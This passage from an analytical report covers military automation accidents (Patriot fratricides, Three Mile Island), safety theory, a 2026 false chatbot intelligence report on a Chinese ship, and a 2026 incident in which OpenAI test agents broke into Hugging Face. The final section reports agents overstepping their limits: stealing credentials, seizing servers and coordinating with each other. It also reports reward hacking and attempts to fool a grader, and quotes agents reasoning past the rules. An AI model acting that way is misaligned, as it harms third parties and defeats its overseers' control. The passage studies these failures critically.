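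Accounts differ on what the batteries had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators at both batteries and the command center had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley describes a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. There was no missile, but the interceptor searched for one with its own sensor as it approached and detected the F/A-18.

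*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a political scientist's study of software in military accidents, includes a detail that may reconcile the two accounts. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. If this happened on 2 April, the missile that the batteries reported may have been a false track created as their radars followed White's aircraft. The two reports would then have had a single cause, though the command center probably thought they confirmed each other.

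An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation reflected hindsight bias. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the order largely took the Patriot out of the war. Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more Iraqi missiles came.

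### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Patriot did well against enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots had engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The panel estimated that, with about 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of occasions when a battery might have observed a friendly aircraft.

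If there were two million such occasions and a battery wrongly fired on one in a million of them, the expected number of shootdowns would be two, and the chance of at least one would be about 86 percent. The real error rate is not public. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, a hundred times as many as showing that it is below one in 10,000.

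The panel also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for skies with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling, however hard people try to prevent them. A system is interactively complex when its parts affect each other in ways that its operators cannot foresee or observe. It is tightly coupled when one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that nobody can intervene. Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it results from these two properties, even if it is rare.

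His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre (2016) retells in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their pipe closed, and a repair tag for another system covered the light that would have shown this. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. The valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

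Each fault was small, and engineers could have prevented any of them. Perrow argued that a plant has too many parts for anyone to list every way small faults might combine. Loose coupling makes such combinations less dangerous because it gives people time to work out what is happening. For example, people had time to check the false AI report on a Chinese ship in 2026 as it passed along the chain.

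Perrow also saw a conflict over who should control systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for central control, because a small mishap can spread before local staff have conferred, but complexity calls for local control, because only the people nearest the equipment understand its current state. The Patriot had accidents under both kinds of control. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided locally, without the wider picture of the airspace. The order that led to the F/A-18 shootdown came from an officer at a higher command post who had lost track of how the batteries were set.

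The theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. In the F/A-18 case, a radar fault, a precaution and an automatic setting combined with a missile that could find its own target, and few people would have predicted the result. But the Army had plenty of warning about the problems that killed the Tornado's crew. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Ding reports that testing had also shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither corrected this nor taught its operators about it.

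### Scharre on autonomous weapons

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, applied Perrow's theory to weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own. He measured the danger of such a weapon by its damage potential, the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person corrects it. That harm depends on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how quickly someone can intervene.

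People approved or enabled both Patriot shootdowns, so having a person in the chain was not enough to prevent them. Scharre argues that people prevented something worse by stopping the system after each mistake and changing how they used it. A fully autonomous Patriot would have kept misclassifying aircraft like the Tornado until it ran out of missiles. Other batteries with the same software could have made the same mistake at the same time, a result he calls mass fratricide. He thought the F/A-18 shootdown had a rare cause that probably would not have recurred.

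A common-mode failure, in which one event disables several seemingly separate safeguards, can have a similar effect within a single system. The Fukushima nuclear plant could have survived losing either grid power or its backup generators, but in 2011 an earthquake cut off the grid power and caused a tsunami that flooded 12 of the 13 generators.

Military systems also face an enemy who looks for such weaknesses. Stock exchanges have had similar trouble with competing trading programs, but they can halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Scharre points out that nobody can do this in a war.

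### High-reliability organizations and Sagan's test

Another group of researchers studied organizations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. They concluded that staff in these organizations report small errors and learn from them, train constantly for the unexpected, and defer to whoever knows most about the problem at hand, whatever their rank.

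Hawley thinks the Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 or in 2017. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training. Training emphasized fixed drills, and routine transfers moved people on before they became experts. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about trusting automation, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. This is hard to reconcile with his description of the shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, at least for the Tornado. If an outside expert can predict a type of accident 11 years ahead, a better organization can probably make it less likely.

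Even the Navy, which supplies some of the best examples of high reliability, has had serious failures. During one deployment against the Houthis in Yemen, the carrier *Truman* collided with a cargo ship and lost three fighters, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. One of its own escorts shot down one of the fighters.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) against the history of American nuclear weapons. The conditions favored the high-reliability school, because the military had money, discipline and an obvious reason to be careful. No American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, which supports that school, but Sagan found many near misses and concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. In a 1979 false alarm, data from a training tape got into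 the missile-warning computers, and the United States took the first steps toward retaliating against a nonexistent Soviet attack. Sagan also found that units were often reluctant to report their own mistakes, which made it harder to learn from them.

Ding argues that both theories start too late, because they cover how an organization runs a system after it arrives. Many of the decisions that affect safety come years earlier, when contractors write the software. The Patriot's developers gathered feedback from soldiers mostly at the end of development, when it was too expensive to change the design.

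Ding's clearest example is from 1991, when a Patriot failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted soldiers would run the system for so long. Ding says a better Army organization could not have prevented the accident. That seems too strong, since an organization that learned quickly from reported faults would have been more likely to install the fix in time. But he is right that someone has to connect the people who write the software with the people who use it.

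### A language model in the firing chain

Defense contractors have begun putting general-purpose models into military tools. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta. These partnerships aren't evidence that a language model helps decide when a missile battery fires, but the Patriot cases suggest what would change if one did.

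Errors would become harder to investigate. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that the Patriot runs on explicit rules, so the same input produces the same output and "engineers can trace why". The British board could identify the rule that the Tornado matched and recommend a narrower one. A language model has no single rule that engineers could narrow in this way. They could train it on more examples of descending aircraft, but this might change its answers about other aircraft, so they would have to test it again.

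A model could also make the operators' work easier. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft would. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. A language model could have told them that the aircraft was climbing and compared the aircraft's position with the airline schedule.

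However, a model that takes in all the data also connects parts of the system that used to be separate. A mistake in a flight plan could change how the system treats a radar track. In Perrow's terms, this raises interactive complexity, and the one-minute deadline keeps the coupling tight. Several models that exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face break-in, would add more interactions. A model also cannot make up for information that never arrives. In the battery that shot down the Tornado, it would have had the same radar track as the crew, no IFF reply and the same weak link to headquarters.

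### How much a second check helps

People usually deal with an unreliable component by checking its output. A second check adds less if it misses the same errors as the first.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 queries about radar tracks and gets 0.5 percent of them, or 50, wrong. A check that catches 95 percent of errors leaves 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 wrong answers on average. A second check with the same catch rate, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, leaves 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

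If the same model does both checks and misses the same errors each time, the second check catches nothing new, so 2.5 errors remain. In general, the number of errors left is N × e × (1 − c) × (1 − d), where N is the number of queries, e the model's error rate, c the share of errors that the first check catches, and d the share of the first check's misses that the second catches.

| Share of the first check's misses that the second catches | Errors left in 10,000 queries | One error per |
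|---|---|---|
| 95% (independent) | 0.125 | 80,000 queries |
| 50% (partly shared blind spots) | 1.25 | 8,000 queries |
| 0% (identical blind spots) | 2.5 | 4,000 queries |

The assumption that both checks have identical blind spots is probably the worst case. A model that reviews an answer with different instructions or extra data may well catch some of its earlier mistakes. Different models may also share some blind spots, since developers train them on much of the same public text. Engineers have to measure d to know the overlap, and that takes a lot of testing. If one check misses 2.5 errors per 10,000 queries, they need about 400,000 queries to collect 100 missed errors on which to try the second check. Testing each check separately would give 95 percent for both but would not measure the overlap.

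The example also leaves out false alarms, which matter in air defense because a battery that holds fire too often may let a real missile through.

The Tornado's safeguards overlapped in this way. Scharre describes the classification software, the IFF system and the human operator as three independent systems that all failed. But according to the Ministry of Defence, the lack of an IFF reply was one of the characteristics by which the computer recognized a hostile missile. The board also concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The fault on the aircraft therefore caused both the classification and the IFF check to fail. The crew then based their decision on the output of these two systems, as the Army had trained them to do, so they were barely an independent check either.

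### The stolen model in the air-defense command post

Suppose the stolen model in the thief's air-defense command post reads radar tracks, IFF replies, the radar software's classification of each track, and the day's flight plans before it advises the officer. As a safeguard, the engineers have a second copy of the model review every answer. They have no other model as good, and an extra copy costs them little beyond the computers to run it.

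This post nominally has four checks: the radar software, the model, its copy and the officer. If a friendly aircraft's IFF fails and the radar software labels it a missile, the model and its copy will probably both treat that label as evidence. The officer then sees three systems in agreement and has less than a minute left.

The engineers could make the checks more independent by hiding the radar software's label from the model and asking it only which friendly aircraft should be in that part of the sky. That question is closer to the text work that language models do well. The engineers could also bar the post from firing, even in self-defense, whenever its link to headquarters is down, though a real missile might then get through. These measures would work the same way whether or not the state had stolen the model, and a careful state could learn them from the published accounts of 2003.

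A thief would have more trouble investigating an accident than Britain had with the Tornado. The British inquiry took 12 months, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. It had to wait for a study of the aircraft's IFF system, and it had difficulty getting technical data from the United States in a format that British systems could read, even though the two allies were trying to help each other. A thief's investigators could not ask the developer anything. They could run the same radar track through the stolen model again and would probably get the same wrong answer, but they still would not know which other aircraft it would misjudge. The officer on the next shift would need to know that before trusting the model again.

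## The false AI report on a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and officials noticed only after American aircraft were in the air. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests that the chatbot ran on a stolen model. But its mistake passed from one analyst to an armed operation even though people handled it at every step, and the same could happen in the intelligence service of whoever steals a model.

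### From a cargo manifest to aircraft in the air

The analyst worked for a US special operations command and had some intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications). Its answer was that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

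Commanders believed the report and began preparing to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports that, shortly before the operation, other officials checked the original data and found that it did not support the identification of the cargo. They also discovered that the identification had come from a chatbot. The military called off the boarding, and the ship continued on its voyage.

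Accounts of CNN's story differ on whether the analyst or the chatbot combined the public and secret material. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot both. In most other accounts, the chatbot combined them itself. If it did, it must have had access to classified files, which would point to a government system, whereas the analyst could have pasted the material into almost any chatbot.

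### What rests on anonymous sources

The account comes from four people CNN did not name. According to Perfil, two of them described armed personnel getting ready to board, and others confirmed that aircraft were in the air. Accounts differ on whether the two most quoted judgments, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", came from one source or two.

CNN could not find out which tool the analyst used or whether it was a commercial product. But a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so they probably make the same kinds of mistakes as commercial products.

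CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was. A human specialist might also misjudge pumps and valves that have both civilian and nuclear uses, but mistaking furniture for centrifuge parts would be much worse. The ship's name and the exact date are not public, and according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, CNN did not specify where the ship was bound.

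The claim about a war is one person's opinion. Perfil said the public evidence is not enough to tell whether a boarding would have led to a clash. The Maritime Executive said a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but described what actually happened as a misuse of resources.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. A Defense Department official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to the "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

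Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. In their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they write that Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the report. The senators relied on press coverage, so their letter does not independently confirm that the near miss happened. Neither the Pentagon nor an inspector general appears to have announced an investigation or a new rule since.

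### How the standard format hid the chatbot

Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026), a Polish article, likens the incident to money laundering. Someone who reads an answer in a chatbot's window knows its source and can treat it with caution, but someone who receives it as an intelligence report, sent by an analyst through the usual channels, has no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

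Before language models, only a trained person who had spent time on the material could produce a report with the right headings and vocabulary, so a standard format was weak evidence that somebody competent had thought about the contents. A chatbot can now produce that format in seconds, whatever the contents. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that the analyst's second use of AI produced the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to trusting.

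A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one suspicious ship in 1,000 really carries nuclear components. A careful analyst would report 80 percent of the real cases and wrongly report 0.04 percent of the harmless ones. An analyst who passes on a chatbot's answers unchecked would also report 80 percent of the real cases, but 2 percent of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the claim is true = odds beforehand × (chance of a report if true ÷ chance of a report if false).

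The odds before any report are 1 to 999. For the careful analyst, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.0004 = 2,000, so a report is true about 67 percent of the time. For the careless analyst, it is 0.8 ÷ 0.02 = 40, so a report is true about 4 percent of the time. A commander might reasonably send aircraft on the careful analyst's report, but should ask for the manifest if the report comes from the careless analyst.

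If both analysts use the same format, the commander cannot tell which of them wrote a report. When half the analysts work carefully and half rely on a chatbot, only about 7 percent of reports are true, so even the careful analysts' reports become much less useful. These numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on the exact figures. Unmarked chatbot reports make every report in the same format less trustworthy, and commanders who don't know this will trust them all as much as before.

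Everyone who forwarded the report was relying on the same document, so passing it on did not make it more reliable. It may still have looked well supported, because a claim that draws on both public information and intercepts can seem to have two sources, although here a single chatbot had interpreted both. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that it is not known what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

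### The pause before the boarding

A person asked the chatbot, a person sent the report, and other people planned the operation, so there was a "human in the loop" throughout by the usual definition. Chip.pl acknowledges that the safeguard formally worked, since people also found the mistake and stopped the operation, but finds this little comfort given how far the mistake had spread by then.

The last check differed from the earlier steps in two ways. First, the officials had time. Boarding a ship takes planning, and a cargo ship cannot go far while officers make telephone calls, so this operation was much less tightly coupled than a Patriot engagement. Second, they examined the evidence behind the report. If they had only reread the report, they would have found it well formatted and internally consistent, and if they had asked the same chatbot to check it, they might well have got the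 same answer.

It isn't clear what made them look. If the check was a routine step before any boarding, the system had a safeguard, though a late one. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the United States was lucky. The answer affects what lessons to draw from the case, and an inspector general could probably find it with a few interviews.

The same mistake would have been more dangerous if the report had described a missile launcher that was about to move, because commanders would have had a reason to act before anyone opened the original files.

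### The AI Acceleration Strategy

The near miss came a few months after the Pentagon decided to speed up its use of AI. In January 2026 Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, he directed the department to become "AI-first" and to experiment with models from leading American companies. A memo announcing it, which Hindustan Times quotes, called for putting these models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", at every classification level. The plan also included projects on battle management, intelligence and decision-making.

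Much of this access runs through GenAI.mil, a platform the department had launched shortly before. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes the launch announcement, which promised that users could do research and format documents "at unprecedented speed". The ship analyst used AI for both, though it isn't known whether the analyst used GenAI.mil. The department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used the platform within five months, according to TechRadar.

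All of this access was lawful. On 1 May the department announced agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX to run their technology on its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) quotes one of the stated aims, to "streamline data synthesis", which is roughly what the analyst was trying to do.

Access to AI tools expanded faster than the rules for using them. Officials told CNN that tools and safeguards vary across the government, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. One source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. The three senators complained that the strategy treats governance requirements as obstacles to adoption. They also criticized the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum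 25, a Biden-era order on AI in national security.

Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI puts pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. This pressure can lead to unchecked reports even when nobody intends it. If an analyst needs 10 minutes to produce a report with a chatbot and two hours to check it against the original documents, one who skips the check can produce 13 reports in the time a careful colleague needs for one. If superiors mainly notice the number of reports, the careful analyst will look slow and probably start checking less.

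The strategy may not have caused this mistake. The analyst might have used a chatbot anyway, since American intelligence agencies were already working with generative AI before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They also knew its weaknesses. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reports in its headline their view that it should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". By 2026 far more people in the military had access to such tools, and their leaders were urging them to use them. The United States had legal contracts, enormous resources and access to several of the world's best AI companies, but it still gave people the tools before deciding how to check the results.

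### Was this the analyst's mistake?

One could object that the chatbot only answered a question. The analyst did not compare the answer with the manifest, then sent it out in a format that presented it as reliable. The Maritime Executive points out that companies that adopt AI hold the person who delivers a product responsible for it. People also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none.

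The same argument came up over a much worse event in the same war, an American missile strike in late February on a school in Minab, Iran, which the senators also wanted investigated. Many people suspected AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed people for the more than 150 deaths. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators found two main failures: the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note, and some of its systems did not exchange data. The senators, however, cite public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data.

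The objection is right about blame, since the analyst had a duty to check. It is less useful for preventing the next mistake, because a new analyst in the same job would have the same tools and the same reasons to hurry. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton study that found people spend less and less time examining a model's answers and rely on its judgment even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots tend to agree with their users and so give them false confidence. If the analyst asked whether the cargo could be nuclear-related, the chatbot may have been more likely to say yes, but nobody outside the military knows how the analyst phrased the question.

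One of CNN's sources said similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since AI tools became common. Several told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. If that is true, the organization is as responsible for the mistake as any one person.

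Neither side has an error rate to support it yet, because nobody has published how often analysts make comparable mistakes with and without AI. A military with more than a million people using AI tools will see some bad reports even if the tools are good. The evidence does support a simpler point one source made to CNN, that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

### What a thief would have and lack

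A state that uses a stolen frontier model for intelligence analysis could easily make the same mistake. Its analysts would probably be in at least as much of a hurry, because a state that steals a model is usually trying to catch up. Some Chinese firms already advertise their speed at a similar task. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes one, Jing'an, which claims to have cross-checked ship and flight data over a few days, found more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military-related movements. American officials are skeptical of what such firms can do, and the claim does not include how many of the movements were correct.

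The thief would have no supplier to ask for help, but also none that could refuse its requests. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon canceled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such a refusal would have made no difference to the Chinese ship, because neither guardrail covers a question about a cargo manifest.

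Four people told CNN about the mistake, so every American intelligence unit has had a chance to hear about it. In a state that keeps its stolen model secret, a similar near miss might stay within one headquarters, and another unit could repeat it a month later. One advantage of secrecy is that the state might let only a few dozen trained analysts use the model, far fewer than the three million people the Pentagon had in mind.

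Secrecy would also make it harder to trace a claim to its origin. In the American case, the analyst's use of an ordinary report format hid the chatbot's role, and officials uncovered it once they looked. A state using a stolen model would have a reason to hide the model's role on purpose, since naming it in a report would reveal the theft to every reader. If its navy were about to board a foreign freighter and an officer asked where the claim about the cargo came from, the analyst might not be allowed to answer. The state could reduce this problem by marking such reports as machine-assisted without naming the model. If its forces already used legal models, as China's security apparatus uses DeepSeek's, the mark would not reveal the theft, and the officer would at least know to ask for the manifest.

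## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: exceeding instructions

The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo only produced text, and people acted on its mistake, but an agent can take the wrong action itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI did not connect them with the break-in until a week after it ended. OpenAI and outside researchers have both published long accounts that show in unusual detail how agents come to exceed their instructions.

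### The test and its rules

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which it must use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions identified the flaw and included a warning that any other approach would fail, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organization that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their report.

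Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The agent could run commands and install software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and let some agents work on a task far longer than a paying customer could, in many cases for days.

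About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its training had emphasized persistence and teamwork with other agents. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Many of the tasks had no solution, so an agent given one of them could not pass the test within the rules. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the named flaw, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

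### From 8 July to 20 July

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, one agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in the package store, where other agents found it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments.

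The agents worked out early on how to calculate the flags without attacking the target programs. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag and reject the calculated ones. They therefore looked for a way to fool the grader, and their search for information about the check led to the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, OpenAI did not run such a check, and the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

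- On 10 July an agent found the login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the public internet and shared them on the message board.
- Early on 11 July an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and by the afternoon one of them was running its own commands on Hugging Face's machines.
- By early on 12 July, less than 13 hours after that, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. At about 01:30 UTC many agents stopped at once, for reasons METR could not determine, and the attack began to fade.
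- On 13 July Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.
- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.
- On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity inside its own research systems.
- On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, which had already found two of them stolen. OpenAI stopped the tests and disclosed its part the next day.

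About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 already active on the message board. OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's own code, which never went into use. On the way, they used accounts and computers belonging to customers of two other companies.

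Nobody has reported that the agents destroyed anything at Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious as it mapped out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the agents wrote about the limits

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and METR had this reasoning from about 1,300 runs. In it, many agents identified the attack as out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

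A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private data set to ask for access, and proposed this on the message board. Although the agents were taking over the company's servers, another agent vetoed the misleading email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and it was never sent. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. Some wrote that it was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it.

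METR had an AI model sort the reasons 100 agents gave for joining. An agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven hoped to learn about the grader or get access to it, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 25 had an assignment from another agent. A researcher at OpenAI pointed out to METR that the models had learned in training to collaborate with other agents, which may have made their messages look like instructions.

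OpenAI's report describes the motive more simply, as cheating by finding the solutions online. METR thinks that most agents wanted to understand the grader. On either account, the agents broke into a company to raise a test score. METR's evidence is more detailed, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, did the sorting, and METR's researchers had no time to check it.

### The causes each report names

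OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal. Unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could spend more effort on a task were more likely to join the board.

It also found causes in the model's training, where reward hacking, or earning a task's reward in a way its designers did not intend, had become more common. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by comparing its own version with a hidden original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time through a website that had no setting for the time. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine,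 changed the time and was also rewarded. Each reward made similar behavior more likely. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, the agents probed systems outside their task more and more often.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a short public summary, calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The actions did conflict with the goals OpenAI had in mind, but the agents were doing roughly what they had learned to do from the rewards in training.

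METR also blames the impossible tasks, along with the number of agents running at once and the budgets that let some run for days. It did not study the training or OpenAI's safeguards because the two organizations had agreed to leave these out. The reports support each other less than they seem to, since METR's work informed OpenAI's and OpenAI chose the data that METR received.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been leaving each other notes since 12 May. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent doing this and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the gap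 it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response had not understood that agents were communicating with each other.

A high-reliability organization would have learned from these small errors, but OpenAI's staff treated each one as a separate technical fault. The company now runs software that reads its models' reasoning, and says the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Showing that the software would have caught a known incident is easier than showing that it will catch the next one.

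### Why no one needs to give the order

A simple model shows how impossible tasks, persistence and broad access work together. Suppose that an agent tends to choose the route with the highest value, where

value of a route = p × R − w × v.

Here p is the chance that the route succeeds, and R is the reward for success. v is 1 if the route breaks a limit and 0 if not, and w is the weight that training has given to respecting limits. Training pushes a real model's behavior in this direction, though the model does not calculate this.

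Suppose R is 100. An allowed route that succeeds half the time is worth 50, and a forbidden route with a 1 percent chance of success is worth at most 1, so the agent follows the rules even if w is zero. If the task is impossible within the rules, the allowed route is worth 0 and the forbidden route is worth 1 − w, so the agent takes the forbidden route whenever w is less than 1. An agent that followed the rules on every solvable task can therefore break them on the first task it cannot solve. Rewarding forbidden shortcuts in training lowers w, which is what OpenAI found in its own records.

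A persistent agent has time to find out that the allowed routes do not work. A less persistent one would report failure, which is often what its operator would prefer. If an agent stuck on an impossible task has a 1 percent chance each hour of starting on a forbidden route, the chance that it does so within 48 hours is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38 percent.

An agent's permissions determine how far it can go. An agent with no tools can only write a bad answer. OpenAI's agents had a command line, a store they shared with thousands of others and, once some of them had got past the network restrictions, access to the internet. The message board also made one agent's discovery available to all of them. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into another company, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. Usually only one or two would then get in, but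 a message board could let hundreds follow.

Operators expect an agent to infer the unstated limits of its mandate. A person told to use one particular flaw in one particular program would understand that breaking into another company was forbidden, even if nobody had said so. Many of the agents understood this too, so a lack of information does not explain what they did. In the formula's terms, they gave the limit too little weight. They gave a great deal of weight to the rule about the named flaw because they believed the grader enforced it, and they spent much of their effort on appearing to have followed it.

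Spelling out more limits would thus help only as far as training has taught the model to respect them. Tests by the British government provide some of the evidence on how well training does this.

### The UK institute's tests

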